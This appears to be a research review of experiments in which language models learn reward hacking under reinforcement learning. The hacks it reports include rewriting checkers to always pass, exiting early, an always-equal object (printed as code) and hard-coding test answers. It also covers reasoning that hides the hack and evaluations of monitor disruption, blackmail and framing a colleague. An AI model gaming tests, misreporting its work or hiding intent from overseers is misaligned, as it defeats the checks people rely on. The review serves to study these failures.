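The Countdown checker covers the whole task, so a wrong answer passes only if the model has changed the puzzle or the checker. This makes the gap between the two rewards an unusually clean measure of hacking. However, the gap misses cases where the model replaces the checker but also solves the puzzle, because both rewards are then 1.

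The prompt neither describes nor forbids these exploits. It tells the model to output edited versions of the files and says that it will earn a reward only if the test passes. A comment beside the blank expression reads "edit this!", which is the clearest sign that the rest should stay as it is. The model also has to write out the checker in every answer, and a checker that always returns `True` is much shorter than the original.

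### Eight models without demonstrations

Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight open models with GRPO and no demonstrations. The models had three to eight billion parameters and came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families and Meta's Llama family. Each model made five passes through 4,000 puzzles and generated eight answers per puzzle on each pass, for a total of 160,000 answers.

Only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a version specialised for programming, learned to hack. The 3B model ended up hacking on about 60% of held-out puzzles. The other six models got better at solving the puzzles, even though any of the four hacks in the table would have earned them full reward.

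This is to be expected if the six models rarely or never produced a hack at the start. At a constant rate of one in 10,000, a hack would appear only about 16 times in 160,000 answers.

One of the six models was Qwen3-4B, which found the `run_tests()` exploit without help in the other experiments. The difference may be due as much to training settings as to the exploits themselves. The learning rate in the Countdown-Code experiments was 0.000003, less than a twentieth of the rate in the `run_tests()` experiments, so each rewarded hack may have changed the model much less. But the two rates aren't directly comparable, because Khalifa and colleagues updated all of Qwen3-4B's weights, while the `run_tests()` experiments used LoRA, which usually needs a higher rate.

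### About 187 hacks in 15,599 answers

For demonstrations, the researchers collected about 16,000 answers from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, along with summaries of its reasoning. They kept the 15,599 that earned the proxy reward, as developers commonly do with this kind of data. About 1.2% of these, or roughly 187, were hacks. When o4-mini couldn't find a solution, it sometimes cheated, for example by making the checker return `True`. The filter could not remove these answers because hacks, by definition, earn the proxy reward.

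The researchers took the six models that had not learned to hack, fine-tuned them on this data, again with five passes, and then ran reinforcement learning on new puzzles. At the start of reinforcement learning, the models still almost never hacked. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B then learned to hack on most puzzles, and their hacking rates peaked between 80% and 90%. Qwen3-8B took noticeably longer. As hacking increased, both models' true reward fell, so they were no longer solving puzzles that they had been able to solve.

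The other four models were more resistant. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero throughout. The three smallest, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and Qwen3-4B, stayed below 20%.

Even a 1.2% share of hacks may be enough for reinforcement learning to reinforce hacking. Assuming that each step used 32 puzzles, the model produced 256 answers per step. If it hacked at the same rate as in its training data, about three of those answers would be hacks, just above the threshold of 1.92 per step that Lyu and colleagues found in their mathematics runs.

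Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, later measured the starting rate directly. They wanted a model that reliably learned to hack so they could test a way of removing the behaviour. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B with the same data, code and settings as Khalifa and colleagues, after which it hacked in 4.7% of its answers, or about 12 in every 256.

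The student therefore hacked about four times as often as its demonstrations. One plausible reason is that o4-mini cheated when it couldn't find a solution, and the student learned to do the same. With only eight billion parameters, the student would get stuck more often and so cheat more often. Nobody has tested this explanation, but if it is right, the share of hacks in a dataset can understate how often a weaker model will produce them.

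When Ward and colleagues continued with ordinary GRPO, the model ended up replacing the checker in most of its answers. Training collapsed in two of the three runs, and the models became much worse at solving puzzles in a version of the task where cheating was impossible.

The starting rate can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-3.1-8B trained on the same 187 or so hacks and never took them up. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that its architecture or pretraining may be responsible. The model could have copied fewer of the hacks during fine-tuning, or copied them and then found honest solutions often enough to displace them. Measuring its starting rate, as with Qwen3-8B, would help distinguish these possibilities.

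### The same training without the hacks

Fine-tuning on 15,599 answers teaches a model the file format, a style of reasoning and a good deal of arithmetic, any of which might have made exploits easier to find. To check this, Khalifa and colleagues removed the hacks from the demonstrations and ran the same reinforcement learning. Hacking stayed near zero, and the true reward reached about 0.78.

The difference in outcome therefore came from the small share of hacks, not from distillation itself. In both cases, the loophole was open and a hack would have earned full reward. Lyu and colleagues' control runs ended the same way.

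Practice at honest solutions can't explain the difference between the two runs, because the contaminated data contained almost exactly the same ones.

Removing the hacks was easy here because the researchers could compute the true reward for every demonstration, which developers can rarely do for real tasks.

### Raising the share of hacks

Khalifa and colleagues tested whether the resistant small models had seen too few hacks by fine-tuning them on smaller datasets of 2,000 answers, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. The models then reliably learned to hack during reinforcement learning, even at 5%.

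The 5% dataset contains only 100 hacks, about half as many as the original data, so the number of hacks can't explain why the small models learned from this dataset and not from the original. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that small models need a higher concentration of hacks, whereas Souly and colleagues, in their work on poisoned training data, found that a fixed number of bad examples was enough regardless of the size of the dataset.

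Another explanation involves reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce the proportions in its data, so the share of hacks in that data largely determines how many appear among the model's first few thousand answers during reinforcement learning. The share of hacks should then matter more than their number, whatever the size of the model.

However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the share of hacks. The 5% dataset also has only 1,900 honest solutions, compared with about 15,400 in the original. With less practice, the models may have solved fewer puzzles honestly, which would leave more groups in which a hack was the only success. Among the three small datasets, the number of hacks rises with the share, from 100 to 200 to 400. The dataset with 400 hacks must also include repeated or additional ones, since the original data had only about 187.

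A higher share should mainly make hacking begin sooner. If the time before hacking begins is inversely proportional to the starting rate, as it was for Lyu and colleagues, going from 1.2% to 5% would cut that time to about a quarter. A higher share would also raise the final rate in a run of fixed length, because hacking would have more time to spread. The small models' resistance to the original data could therefore have been partly a slow start, and a longer run might have produced more hacking.

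### Which hack the model learns

The models trained with demonstrations also cheated in different ways from those trained without them. Khalifa and colleagues examined in detail the hacks of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had learned to hack only after seeding, and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned from reward alone. The last three rows of the table give percentages of each model's hacks, and a hack can count in more than one row.

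| | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, seeded | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, unseeded |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking rate at temperature 0 | 96.3% | 60.7% |
| Hacking rate at temperature 1 | 85.0% | 60.0% |
| Changed `test.py` (temperature 1) | 99.96% | 0% |
| Changed the target (temperature 1) | 0.04% | 100% |
| Changed the numbers (temperature 1) | 0.06% | 7.5% |

Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and at 0 the model always picks the most probable token. The seeded model's hacking rate of 85% at temperature 1 is consistent with the peak of 80% to 90% during training. The rate rises to 96% at temperature 0 because replacing the checker had become the model's most probable response to nearly every puzzle.

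On the puzzle with target 57, the seeded model tried a few combinations, wrote that an exhaustive search had failed, and decided to override the test. It had not searched exhaustively, and the puzzle has a solution. Its reasoning had titled sections of first-person progress notes, a layout it presumably copied from o4-mini's summaries. The model seems to have learned the whole routine of a failed search followed by a new checker.

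The unseeded model's answer looks more like a mistake. It tried three combinations, which came to 29, 163 and 175, and wrote that the puzzle might contain an error. It then chose 175 as the closest result, although 29 is much closer to 57, and wrote 175 into the file as the target. A model could easily do this without trying to cheat, and reinforcement learning would still reward it. The early exploits in EleutherAI's experiments mostly looked unintended too.

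This suggests that a model trained only on reward starts from its own mistakes, while a seeded model starts from its teacher's hacks. But the two models also differ in size, and the researchers updated all the weights of the 3B model but used LoRA for the 7B model. A larger model might have been more likely to rewrite the checker even without demonstrations.

In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) seeded Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct by fine-tuning it on o4-mini's Countdown-Code answers, 10% of which were hacks, and then trained it with GRPO. The model stopped doing the arithmetic and rewrote `test.py` instead, with a hacking rate above 96%.

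They ran each returned `solution.py` against the original checker, so an answer that changed only the target would still have passed and would not have counted as a hack. The model must therefore have altered `test.py` in more than 96% of its answers. When the same 3B model learned from reward alone, it changed the target in all its hacks and never touched `test.py`, so model size can't explain the difference.

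The two experiments also differed in their prompts and training settings. Damani and colleagues added a line to the prompt telling the model that it must make sure the tests pass. They describe the task as returning `test.py` unchanged, but the prompt they print doesn't include that instruction. These details seem unlikely to have moved the model so completely from one hack to another, and the demonstrations are the simplest explanation.

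The model hacked even though it could learn to solve the puzzles honestly. Damani and colleagues also trained it with an additional reward for answers that resembled the demonstrations, 90% of which were honest. This raised its accuracy on the puzzles from 20% to 60%, with a hacking rate of about 1%.

A KL penalty was much less effective. Hacking stayed above 96% with a beta of 0, 0.001 or 0.01. The penalty measured divergence from a model that had already learned the hack from demonstrations. If that model hacked in 1% of its answers, always hacking would require a KL divergence of at least ln(100), or about 4.6. With a beta of 0.01, the penalty would be at least 0.046, which is small compared with the gain from raising the reward on an unsolved puzzle from 0 to 1. The penalty would be larger if the hack had been rarer, but only in proportion to the logarithm of its rarity.

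### Copying a hack and selecting one

Demonstrations can contain several kinds of hack, so they don't fully determine which one the model will use. After fine-tuning, Ward and colleagues' model replaced the checker in 2.0% of its answers, removed a rule from it in 1.6% and changed the puzzle in 0.8%. Reinforcement learning then favoured replacing the checker.

When the researchers penalised the model only for replacing the checker, it stopped doing so and began, in about 26% of its answers, to remove the rule that each number be used once. Different penalties led to similar results, and in both cases the model turned to the most common of the hacks that were still rewarded. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that training favours the more probable of two equally rewarded answers. But with only three hacks to compare, the pattern could also reflect how easy each one is to carry out.

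Reinforcement learning therefore mostly selects among the demonstrated hacks. A model can still discover a hack that wasn't demonstrated, but training puts little pressure on it to do so once a copied hack works on every puzzle.

### Hard-coded answers on HumanEval

Khalifa and colleagues also tested whether models trained on number puzzles would cheat on ordinary programming problems. They used HumanEval, a standard collection of short Python exercises, in the same two-file format. The models saw up to three tests for each problem, and the researchers hid the rest.

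A program that passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones may be a hack or may just have a bug. The researchers used GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, to distinguish the two. The model classified programs as hacks if they copied values from the visible tests or returned fixed answers designed to pass them.

Some cases are easy to classify. One exercise is to write a function that returns the largest number smaller than n that divides n evenly. The visible tests use 3 and 7, and the answer for both is 1. The trained Qwen2.5-7B wrote a function that always returns 1, with a comment saying that this was to make the test pass. On another exercise, Qwen3-8B wrote a function that returned the expected answers for the two visible inputs and 0 for everything else.

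After reinforcement learning on Countdown-Code, about 40% of Qwen3-8B's programs that passed the visible tests were hacks, according to GPT-5-nano's classifications. The figure was between 12% and 17% for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and all these rates were higher than before training. The hacks hard-coded answers, whereas the seeded models had practised replacing the checker. If these rates are right, the models had learned something broader than the one hack they had practised.

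Llama-3.1-8B's results are hard to fit into that account. The model never learned to hack on Countdown-Code, so reinforcement learning had almost no hacking to strengthen. Yet the share of hacks among its HumanEval programs that passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones, as judged in the evaluation, rose from 0 to 56% after fine-tuning, then fell to 41% after reinforcement learning. The few hacks in the demonstrations may have taught it a habit that showed up only in programming. Alternatively, five passes through thousands of number puzzles may have made it a worse programmer, more likely to fall back on fixed answers.

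The right comparison here is a model given the same training on clean demonstrations, because it would have had as much practice with number puzzles. Hacking on HumanEval and LeetCode problems fell as Khalifa and colleagues increased the reward's penalty for hacking, which does point towards the hacks themselves. The percentages for Llama also come from a subset of programs that can be very small. The researchers warn that a single hack can produce a rate of 100% if only one program fails the hidden tests.

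The judge also matters a great deal. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of reward hacking by coding agents, reports that language models are highly effective at detecting hacks in unambiguous cases. Many HumanEval cases are ambiguous, because a clumsy program and a deliberate hack can look much the same when only two or three tests are visible.

Khalifa and colleagues compared GPT-5-nano's verdicts with those of human annotators. The verdicts matched on 75% to 96% of HumanEval programs, depending on the model being judged, and on 88% to 97% of LeetCode programs. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, ranged from 0.63 to 0.78 on HumanEval.

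The figures reported for Qwen3-8B after fine-tuning, 75% agreement and a kappa of 0.70, are inconsistent with each other. When two raters give yes-or-no verdicts and agree 75% of the time, kappa can't be higher than about 0.53. If the 75% is correct, the annotators disagreed with a quarter of the judge's verdicts on that model. An error rate that high could account for a good part of the smaller increases, though probably not for Qwen3-8B's 40%.

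## Describing the exploits in the prompt of Olmo and GPT-OSS models

Hack hints are easier to use than demonstrations because they don't require a stronger model that sometimes cheats or an extra round of fine-tuning. Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) described three exploits in the prompt, asked the models not to use them, and then rewarded any program that passed the tests. They report that all four of their models learned to hack under most settings.

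Golechha and colleagues' work, published in March 2026, replicates Anthropic's 2025 study. Anthropic told models about exploits, either in the prompt or through synthetic documents, and trained them on coding tasks from its own production environments. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes the misalignment that followed as strong and consistent, including sabotage and cooperation with malicious actors. Outsiders don't have the weights of Anthropic's models or the details of its training, so Golechha and colleagues rebuilt the experiment from public models, problems and software.

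### Three exploits that work on every problem

The problems come from CodeContests, a collection of competitive programming tasks. Golechha and colleagues started with an easier collection, APPS, then switched to CodeContests and removed the problems that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve in one try. Sonnet scored only about 5% on the remaining problems. Hacking became more consistent after this change, especially in the more capable models, which fits the advantage calculation.

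The environment is open to three exploits, all of which also existed in Anthropic's production environments. Two are the early exit and the conftest.py file that rewrites the test results, both described earlier. The third uses an object that equals everything. Python lets programmers define what `==` means for their own objects, and an answer can abuse this as follows:

```python
class AlwaysEqual:
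    def __eq__(self, other):
        return True

def solution(text):
    return AlwaysEqual()
```

A test such as `assert solution("3 4") == "7"` compares the returned object with "7" by calling the object's own method, which returns `True`. All three exploits work on every problem in the set, so a model can use them without reading the problem.

Each answer can earn two rewards. The first has a weight of 1 and is for putting the reasoning inside the required tags. The second has a weight of 4 and is for passing the tests, but only if the tags are also correct. An answer with correct tags therefore earns 5 if it passes the tests and 1 if it fails, and an answer with incorrect tags earns nothing.

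The weights make no difference when every answer in a group has the right format, because GRPO rescales the rewards. They matter early in training, when formats vary. In a group of 16 with one pass, eight well-formatted failures and seven badly formatted answers, a weight of 4 for passing tests and 1 for format gives the pass an advantage of about 3.5 and each well-formatted failure about 0.2. Equal weights would give them about 2.3 and 0.6, so the model would learn more about tags and less about passing tests.

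Methods like GRPO limit how far a single update can move a token's probability. If the limit is 20% in each direction, an update can raise a probability of 0.01 to at most 0.012, which is very little for a token that begins a rare exploit. DAPO, the GRPO variant that Golechha and colleagues used, sets the upper and lower limits separately, a feature called the decoupled clip. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains that a higher upper limit encourages exploration by allowing larger increases for tokens with a positive advantage, while a tight lower limit keeps the model from abandoning an option too early.

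The four models were Olmo 3 7B, Olmo 3.1 32B, GPT-OSS 20B and GPT-OSS 120B. The Olmo developers publish their whole training process and checkpoints from each stage, so Golechha and colleagues could start from versions that had been trained to follow instructions but not trained further. OpenAI trained the GPT-OSS models to reason before releasing them. Only Olmo 3 7B is small by the standards of the earlier experiments.

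### A description and a prohibition

In the prompted condition, the system prompt describes the three exploits and explicitly asks the model not to use them. *Shallow Beliefs* contains a similar prompt, adapted from Anthropic's, that does not forbid the exploits. It says that some training environments may be vulnerable to "reward hacks" and gives a worked example of each. In the early-exit example, a user asks for a function that checks whether one list contains another and supplies the tests, and the sample answer just calls `sys.exit(0)`.

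Golechha and colleagues trained each model with a KL penalty of 0, 0.005 and 0.02. All four models learned to hack at most of these values, though the researchers could not get GPT-OSS 120B to hack consistently. One run with Olmo 32B learned to hack and then stopped. In several long runs, the reward collapsed to almost zero, and the model then learned to hack again, more robustly. The researchers have no explanation for this.

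They also compared several styles of hint on Olmo 32B, including full code, a detailed description in English and a subtle hint, with KL penalties of up to 0.1. The detailed description produced hacking most consistently, and lower penalties produced it faster. The detailed description probably beat the subtle hint because it left less for the model to work out, but it is less clear why it beat working code, which the model could copy.

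Golechha and colleagues had a different reason for avoiding code. They suspected that a model shown the code would learn only to copy text from its prompt, a simple skill with no particular connection to bad behaviour. They report that English worked better than code for producing emergent misalignment, but the scores from their comparison of hint styles don't clearly support this. None of the three highest malign generalisation scores they list came from detailed English. The scores of 8.6% and 4.4% came from a style labelled "sutl", presumably the subtle hint, and the score of 4.9% came from a run with code hints.

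### Six instructions about hacking

Golechha and colleagues tested how much the prompt's instructions about hacking matter. They trained Olmo 7B six times with the same description of the exploits and a KL penalty of 0.02, changing only the text added at the end. One run had no added text, and one had neutral text. The other four respectively added an instruction not to hack, a statement that hacking was misaligned, a statement that hacking was acceptable, and an explicit request to hack.

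The model learned to hack in all six runs. Hacking appeared soonest with the prompt additions that encouraged it and latest with those that did not, including the prohibition, as expected if the instruction mainly changes the base hack rate. If the model occasionally breaks the prohibition, the prohibition only delays hacking, because an exploit that passes the tests earns reward regardless of the prompt.

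The encouraging versions of the prompt have a second purpose, known as inoculation prompting. If a model hacks because its developers asked it to, training should not teach it that it is the kind of model that cheats, so the hacking should not spread into other bad behaviour. Anthropic found that this worked, but Golechha and colleagues did not. Their runs with encouraging prompts had the highest rates of misalignment on the two most sensitive evaluations. When a commenter on the post questioned how strong this evidence was, Golechha and colleagues agreed that the rates were too low and the error bars too wide to draw much of a conclusion.

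Jose and Stastny obtained a clearer result in *Shallow Beliefs*, with five runs per condition on a larger model, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. Their prompt described two exploits, the early exit and returning fixed answers to the known tests. Under this prompt, only the models that learned to hack became more misaligned. When the prompt also presented hacking as acceptable, the models still learned to hack, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that had not learned to hack. One of these additions included the sentence "Please reward hack whenever you get the opportunity" and the explanation that this would help the developers find flaws in their environments.

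The two experiments differ in model, environment and evaluations, so each result could be correct for its own setting. But the 7B experiment had only one run per instruction and little misalignment to prevent, so it could easily have missed an effect that five runs of a 70B model would reveal.

### How much misalignment followed

Golechha and colleagues started with six evaluations from Anthropic's study and dropped two. One asked models about their goals. Open models often replied that they had none, and the original grader marked this answer as misaligned. The other offered the model a chance to copy itself elsewhere, but the offer was written in a simple cipher that most open models could not read.

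Two of the remaining four are sets of questions. One set comes from the original paper on emergent misalignment, and the other is about alignment itself, so its answers may touch on topics like self-preservation. The other two place the model in a longer scenario. In the *Shallow Beliefs* version of Monitor Disruption, a company is about to introduce a system that can detect misalignment in the model, and the model has information it could use for blackmail to prevent this. In Frame Colleague, the model assists with trading at an investment firm and learns that the board will expand the AI's role if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules, and the model can fabricate the evidence.

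Golechha and colleagues also replaced the original graders with a single one, Claude Opus 4.6, which flagged an answer only for clear bad intent, such as deliberate harm or power-seeking. The original graders had sometimes misclassified garbled text as strategic reasoning. The table gives the results they list for the prompted runs with the most egregious misalignment, which are not typical.

| Model | KL beta | Original questions | Alignment questions | Monitor Disruption | Frame Colleague | MGS |
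|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | 0 | 2.1% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 18.0% | 4.0% |
| Olmo 7B | 0.02 | 2.0% | 3.5% | 2.0% | 18.0% | 4.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0 | 1.3% | 1.0% | 18.0% | 4.0% | 4.1% |
| Olmo 32B | 0 | 1.2% | 3.0% | 7.0% | 27.0% | 6.4% |

The last column is the malign generalisation score (MGS), the average rate of misaligned answers. The published scores appear to be too low. The four rates in the first row add up to 24.1, so their average is 6.0%, but the published score is 4.0%, which is the total divided by six. The other rows follow the same pattern, as if the two discarded evaluations still counted as zeros. Averaged over four evaluations, the scores would range from about 6% to nearly 10%. Comparisons between models are unaffected as long as every score has the same divisor.

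Monitor Disruption and Frame Colleague account for 78% to 91% of each total, but they do not rise together. The Olmo models mostly framed the colleague, while GPT-OSS 20B mostly disrupted the monitor. A single average doesn't show this difference, and Golechha and colleagues themselves call it a poor measure when misalignment doesn't increase across the board.

Most hacking models scored higher than their no-hack baseline on Monitor Disruption and Frame Colleague, although the increase for GPT-OSS 120B was minimal. However, the baseline used a KL penalty of 0.02 and three of the four runs in the table used none, so the exploits are not the only difference between those three runs and the baseline. The baseline also had little reward to learn from. In the follow-up to this work, UK AISI says the model solves these problems less than 2% of the time. At 2%, only about 28% of groups of 16 would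 contain at least one honest success. A hacking model soon earns reward on most of its answers, so its weights probably change much more than the baseline's, regardless of what it learns.

In reply to a commenter, the researchers confirmed that Olmo 7B had failed to hack without a KL penalty. If the table reports that run, a model that never learned to hack scored 4.0%, compared with 4.3% for one that did, and both framed the colleague 18% of the time. But an appendix to the same post compares two Olmo 7B runs with these penalties and describes their hacking rates as similar, so the table may report a different run.

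Sampling error is also large. All the rates for the two scenarios are whole percentages, which suggests 100 samples each. With 100 samples, a measured rate of 18% is compatible with a true rate between about 12% and 27%.

For comparison, Golechha and colleagues also fine-tuned Olmo 32B on insecure code, the method that first produced emergent misalignment. The model's MGS rose by about 4 percentage points, again with little change on the two sets of questions. The weak results from reward hacking may therefore reflect open models, or these evaluations, as much as reinforcement learning.

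The models may also have behaved differently if they thought the scenarios were tests. The researchers examined this in only one misaligned model, an Olmo 32B, by adding various sentences to its system prompt. Telling the model that it was being evaluated reduced its misalignment more than telling it to behave ethically, though the effect was small.

### Reasoning that leaves out the hack

Models in these experiments write out their reasoning before they answer. Golechha and colleagues noticed that Olmo 32B, trained with a KL penalty of 0.02, often reasoned about how to solve the problem honestly and then submitted an exploit. They call this reasoning unfaithful because it does not match the answer. It appeared even though the system prompt stressed that the reasoning must be faithful to the output. Without the penalty, the reasoning usually discussed the exploit before the model submitted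 it.

In June 2026, UK AISI published a follow-up with three pairs of runs on Olmo 32B. The runs in each pair differed only in the penalty, and reasoning was less faithful with it every time. In a single pair of runs on Qwen-2.5-32B, about 70% of the reasoning was unfaithful without the penalty and nearly 100% with it.

The researchers favour an explanation based on how easy these exploits are. A model that can write `sys.exit(0)` without planning it earns the same reward whatever it writes beforehand, so the reward doesn't influence the reasoning. The KL penalty does, because text about cheating is unusual for the starting model and is penalised more than ordinary problem-solving. The penalty made up only about 2% to 3% of the training loss, but little else was influencing the reasoning.

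At the optimum under a KL penalty, two answers with the same reward keep the ratio of probabilities they had in the starting model, so silent hacks would outnumber announced ones only if they already did before training. That seems quite likely here, because a model that has just been told not to hack will rarely write that it plans to, but may still include an exploit in its code. If so, the prohibition in the prompt is partly responsible for the unfaithful reasoning, and removing it should weaken the effect.

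UK AISI tried two remedies. The first was to apply the penalty only to the code, not the reasoning, which cut the unfaithful share roughly in half. Code that carries out an announced plan is less surprising than code that contradicts the reasoning before it, so it incurs a smaller penalty, and one might therefore have expected a larger reduction. The second was to deduct 0.5 points for unfaithful reasoning, compared with the 4 points awarded for passing the tests. This made the reasoning almost entirely faithful, but the model continued to hack.

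Models that hacked with faithful reasoning had about three times the misalignment rate of those with unfaithful reasoning. The researchers suggest that models absorb the behaviour more deeply when they reason openly about cheating, and that those that hack silently have just memorised a trick. The original post also mentions a measurement problem that could explain the gap, since a model that has learned to keep its intentions out of its reasoning may do the same in the evaluations, leaving the grader less to flag.

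A test by a commenter on the original post supports the idea that the exploit is a memorised trick. The commenter deleted the reasoning of one of the released models and had it continue straight to the answer. All 20 samples still contained a hack, which puts the true rate for that model above roughly 80%. The model failed badly at the actual problem but carried out the exploit correctly.

The plots in the original post that cover every run measure what models say about hacking by searching for words connected with the exploits. When the prompt forbids `sys.exit(0)`, a model might mention the call only to reject it, and the search would still count the mention. For the most important runs, the researchers instead used a language model to judge the reasoning. They later found that the GPT-OSS models had learned to write two consecutive passages of reasoning and described the hack in only one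 of them.

### What the hint supplies

Before training, the models without synthetic documents never hacked when the prompt didn't describe the exploits. Golechha and colleagues did not report reinforcement learning runs that lacked both the description and the documents, so some of the models might eventually have found an exploit. The earlier calculations suggest this would have taken a long time, because the starting rate of hacking was too low to measure.

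A hint removes much of that difficulty by describing the exploit in the prompt. A model that has only read about the exploit during earlier training has to recall it on a problem that gives it no reason to. The GPT-OSS models learned to hack with a hint but not with synthetic documents alone. Because the hint stays in the prompt throughout training, the model never has to store the exploit in its weights. It could earn full reward just by learning to use whatever trick the prompt describes.

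The system prompt in the main prompted runs prohibits hacking, so every time a model hacks, it disobeys the prompt and receives the highest available reward. The training therefore teaches disobedience along with cheating, and misalignment in the finished model could come from either. In an environment like the one with `run_tests()`, where the prompt doesn't mention hacking, the training would teach only cheating.

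Some evidence suggests that reward hacking can lead to misalignment even when the model isn't disobeying its prompt. The standard prompt in *Shallow Beliefs* describes the exploits without forbidding them, and Llama-3.3-70B still became misaligned after learning to use them. But the prompt also calls the exploits reward hacks and says that developers try to make their environments robust, so a model could infer that the developers would rather it didn't use them. Misalignment fell when the prompt said the opposite. What a hinted model learns from hacking may therefore depend on how the hint describes it, and a model that found the same exploit by accident would have no such description to learn from.

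## Teaching Olmo and GPT-OSS the exploits through synthetic documents

Golechha and colleagues also trained the same four models on generated documents about the three exploits, then ran reinforcement learning with a prompt that no longer mentioned the exploits. Both Olmo models learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

Teaching exploits through documents is in one respect more realistic than giving a hint, because few developers would describe exploits to a model they were training, but articles about reward hacking could easily end up in its training data. Golechha and colleagues think this may already have happened.

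### From documents to reinforcement learning

The researchers generated about 70,000 documents in the style of news articles, research papers and blog posts, including a blog post that explains the conftest.py exploit. They modelled the collection on the "default" one from Anthropic's study, which neither stresses nor plays down a connection between reward hacking and misalignment. They trained each model on the collection twice, for about 150 million tokens in total, without mixing in ordinary text.

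They then fine-tuned the models on 100,000 examples from the Dolci instruction dataset, again with two passes, for about 216 million tokens. This stage teaches a model to converse with a user, call tools and follow basic instructions. Anthropic used a smaller set of only coding transcripts, but Golechha and colleagues don't think this difference affects the main results.

Each model therefore trained on about 366 million tokens before reinforcement learning began, and another language model had to write about 75 million of them. A hint, by contrast, only adds tokens to each prompt. The document stage could probably be shorter. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic) found that most of the change in its models' hacking came within the first 59 million tokens. *Shallow Beliefs* cites earlier work that implanted beliefs with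 only about 5 million tokens.

Training on the documents can also make a model less capable. Hu and colleagues noticed that their document-trained models wrote correct Python less often than models that weren't trained on the documents. *qwen3-8b-djinnsdf-dolci* is a Qwen3-8B that learned about djinn's faulty checkers through the same two-stage recipe. Its model card describes the second stage as restoring it to a working chat and coding model.

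Golechha and colleagues started with Olmo checkpoints from the end of pretraining and mid-training, before the developers had trained the models to act as assistants. For GPT-OSS, they started with the finished models that OpenAI had released. The hinted runs had used Olmo checkpoints that already followed instructions, so the two Olmo 7B experiments differ in their starting checkpoints as well as in the documents.

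For reinforcement learning, the researchers set the KL penalty to zero and trained each model with two random seeds. They say the procedure differed from the hinted runs only in the prompt, but elsewhere in the post they say they had to encourage exploration before the document-trained models would learn to hack. They did this by enlarging the groups and raising the limit on how much one update can increase a token's probability.

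Both changes make a rare exploit easier to learn. A lone success has an advantage of about 7.9 in a group of 64, compared with 3.9 in a group of 16, and the higher limit lets a single update use more of that advantage. The document-trained models needed these changes, which suggests that they had a lower base hack rate than the hinted ones.

### Knowing an exploit and using it

Before reinforcement learning, Golechha and colleagues asked the models general questions about reward hacking. The models trained on synthetic documents mentioned the specific exploits in 25% to 30% of answers, compared with 0% to 7% for the original models.

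The researchers also gave the models programming problems in vulnerable environments, varying how much the prompts revealed about the exploits. When the prompts didn't describe the exploits, the document-trained models hacked at an extremely low rate and the original models never hacked. The post describes this in one place as largely no increase in the tendency to hack, and in another as an increase. The first description is fair for most purposes, but reinforcement learning can amplify even an extremely low rate of hacking.

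When the prompt mildly encouraged hacking, the document-trained models hacked more than the originals. Golechha and colleagues conclude that the models had learned about the exploits but were not inclined to use them. But the models may also have needed reminding, and a prompt that encourages hacking both reminds the model and gives it permission. A prompt that mentioned reward hacking only to discourage it would help separate these two effects. If hacking still rose, the models had mainly needed the reminder.

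When the prompt described the exploits in full, the Olmo models trained on the documents generally hacked no more than the original models, as expected if the documents had taught them only what the description contains. The GPT-OSS models trained on the documents hacked more than the originals, so they must have learned something else from the documents, perhaps a greater willingness to hack or a better grasp of the details.

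Hu and colleagues measured a comparable gap in a Claude Haiku model. Their documents portrayed Claude as a model that often hacks, but contained no examples of it doing so. They then gave the model simple Python problems along with the grading code. An answer could overwrite the code's test function, and comments in the code pointed out this flaw. The model tried to overwrite the function in 0.09% of its answers and succeeded in 0.03%. Without the documents, it tried in 0.02% and never succeeded. If the success rate stayed at 0.03%, a run of 200 steps with 256 answers each would produce about 15 successful exploits, far fewer than the 234 or more that preceded hacking in Lyu and colleagues' mathematics runs.

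More realistic post-training then reduced the overwriting to zero, or indistinguishably close to it. Golechha and colleagues' instruction tuning comes at the same point, between training on the documents and reinforcement learning, so it may have removed some of the inclination to hack while leaving the knowledge in place. This stage was much shorter than a commercial developer's would be, so its effect could have been smaller. Testing whether the models use the exploits before and after instruction tuning would settle the question.

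### Why GPT-OSS did not learn

Both Olmo models learned to hack with both seeds, and neither GPT-OSS model did with either. With only two seeds per model, a model that learned to hack in half of its runs would still fail both times a quarter of the time. The four GPT-OSS failures together are more convincing, but only if the two model sizes behave alike.

A general tendency to avoid cheating is an unlikely explanation, because EleutherAI's fine-tuned GPT-OSS models hacked without being asked to. GPT-OSS 120B has also found exploits on its own in other coding environments.

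The order of training may explain the difference. The Olmo models were trained on the documents before they were trained as assistants, so they had already learned the exploits when their behavior as assistants formed. The GPT-OSS models got the documents after OpenAI had trained them to reason through problems, so the documents may have added to what they could say about reward hacking without affecting how they solved problems. The experiment can't confirm this, because the models differed in both family and starting point. Researchers could test it by training an Olmo model that is already an assistant on the same documents.

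GPT-OSS may also have solved more of the problems without exploits, which would have left fewer groups in which only an exploit succeeded. This can't be the whole reason, because GPT-OSS 20B learned to hack on the same problems when it had a hint.

### Documents and hints together

Because of a configuration error, Golechha and colleagues also ran the document-trained models with the hinted prompt during reinforcement learning. All four learned to hack, so the documents had not made the GPT-OSS models incapable of learning the exploits from reward. The prompt supplied something these models had lacked in the earlier runs, but a description next to each problem provides a reminder as well as information.

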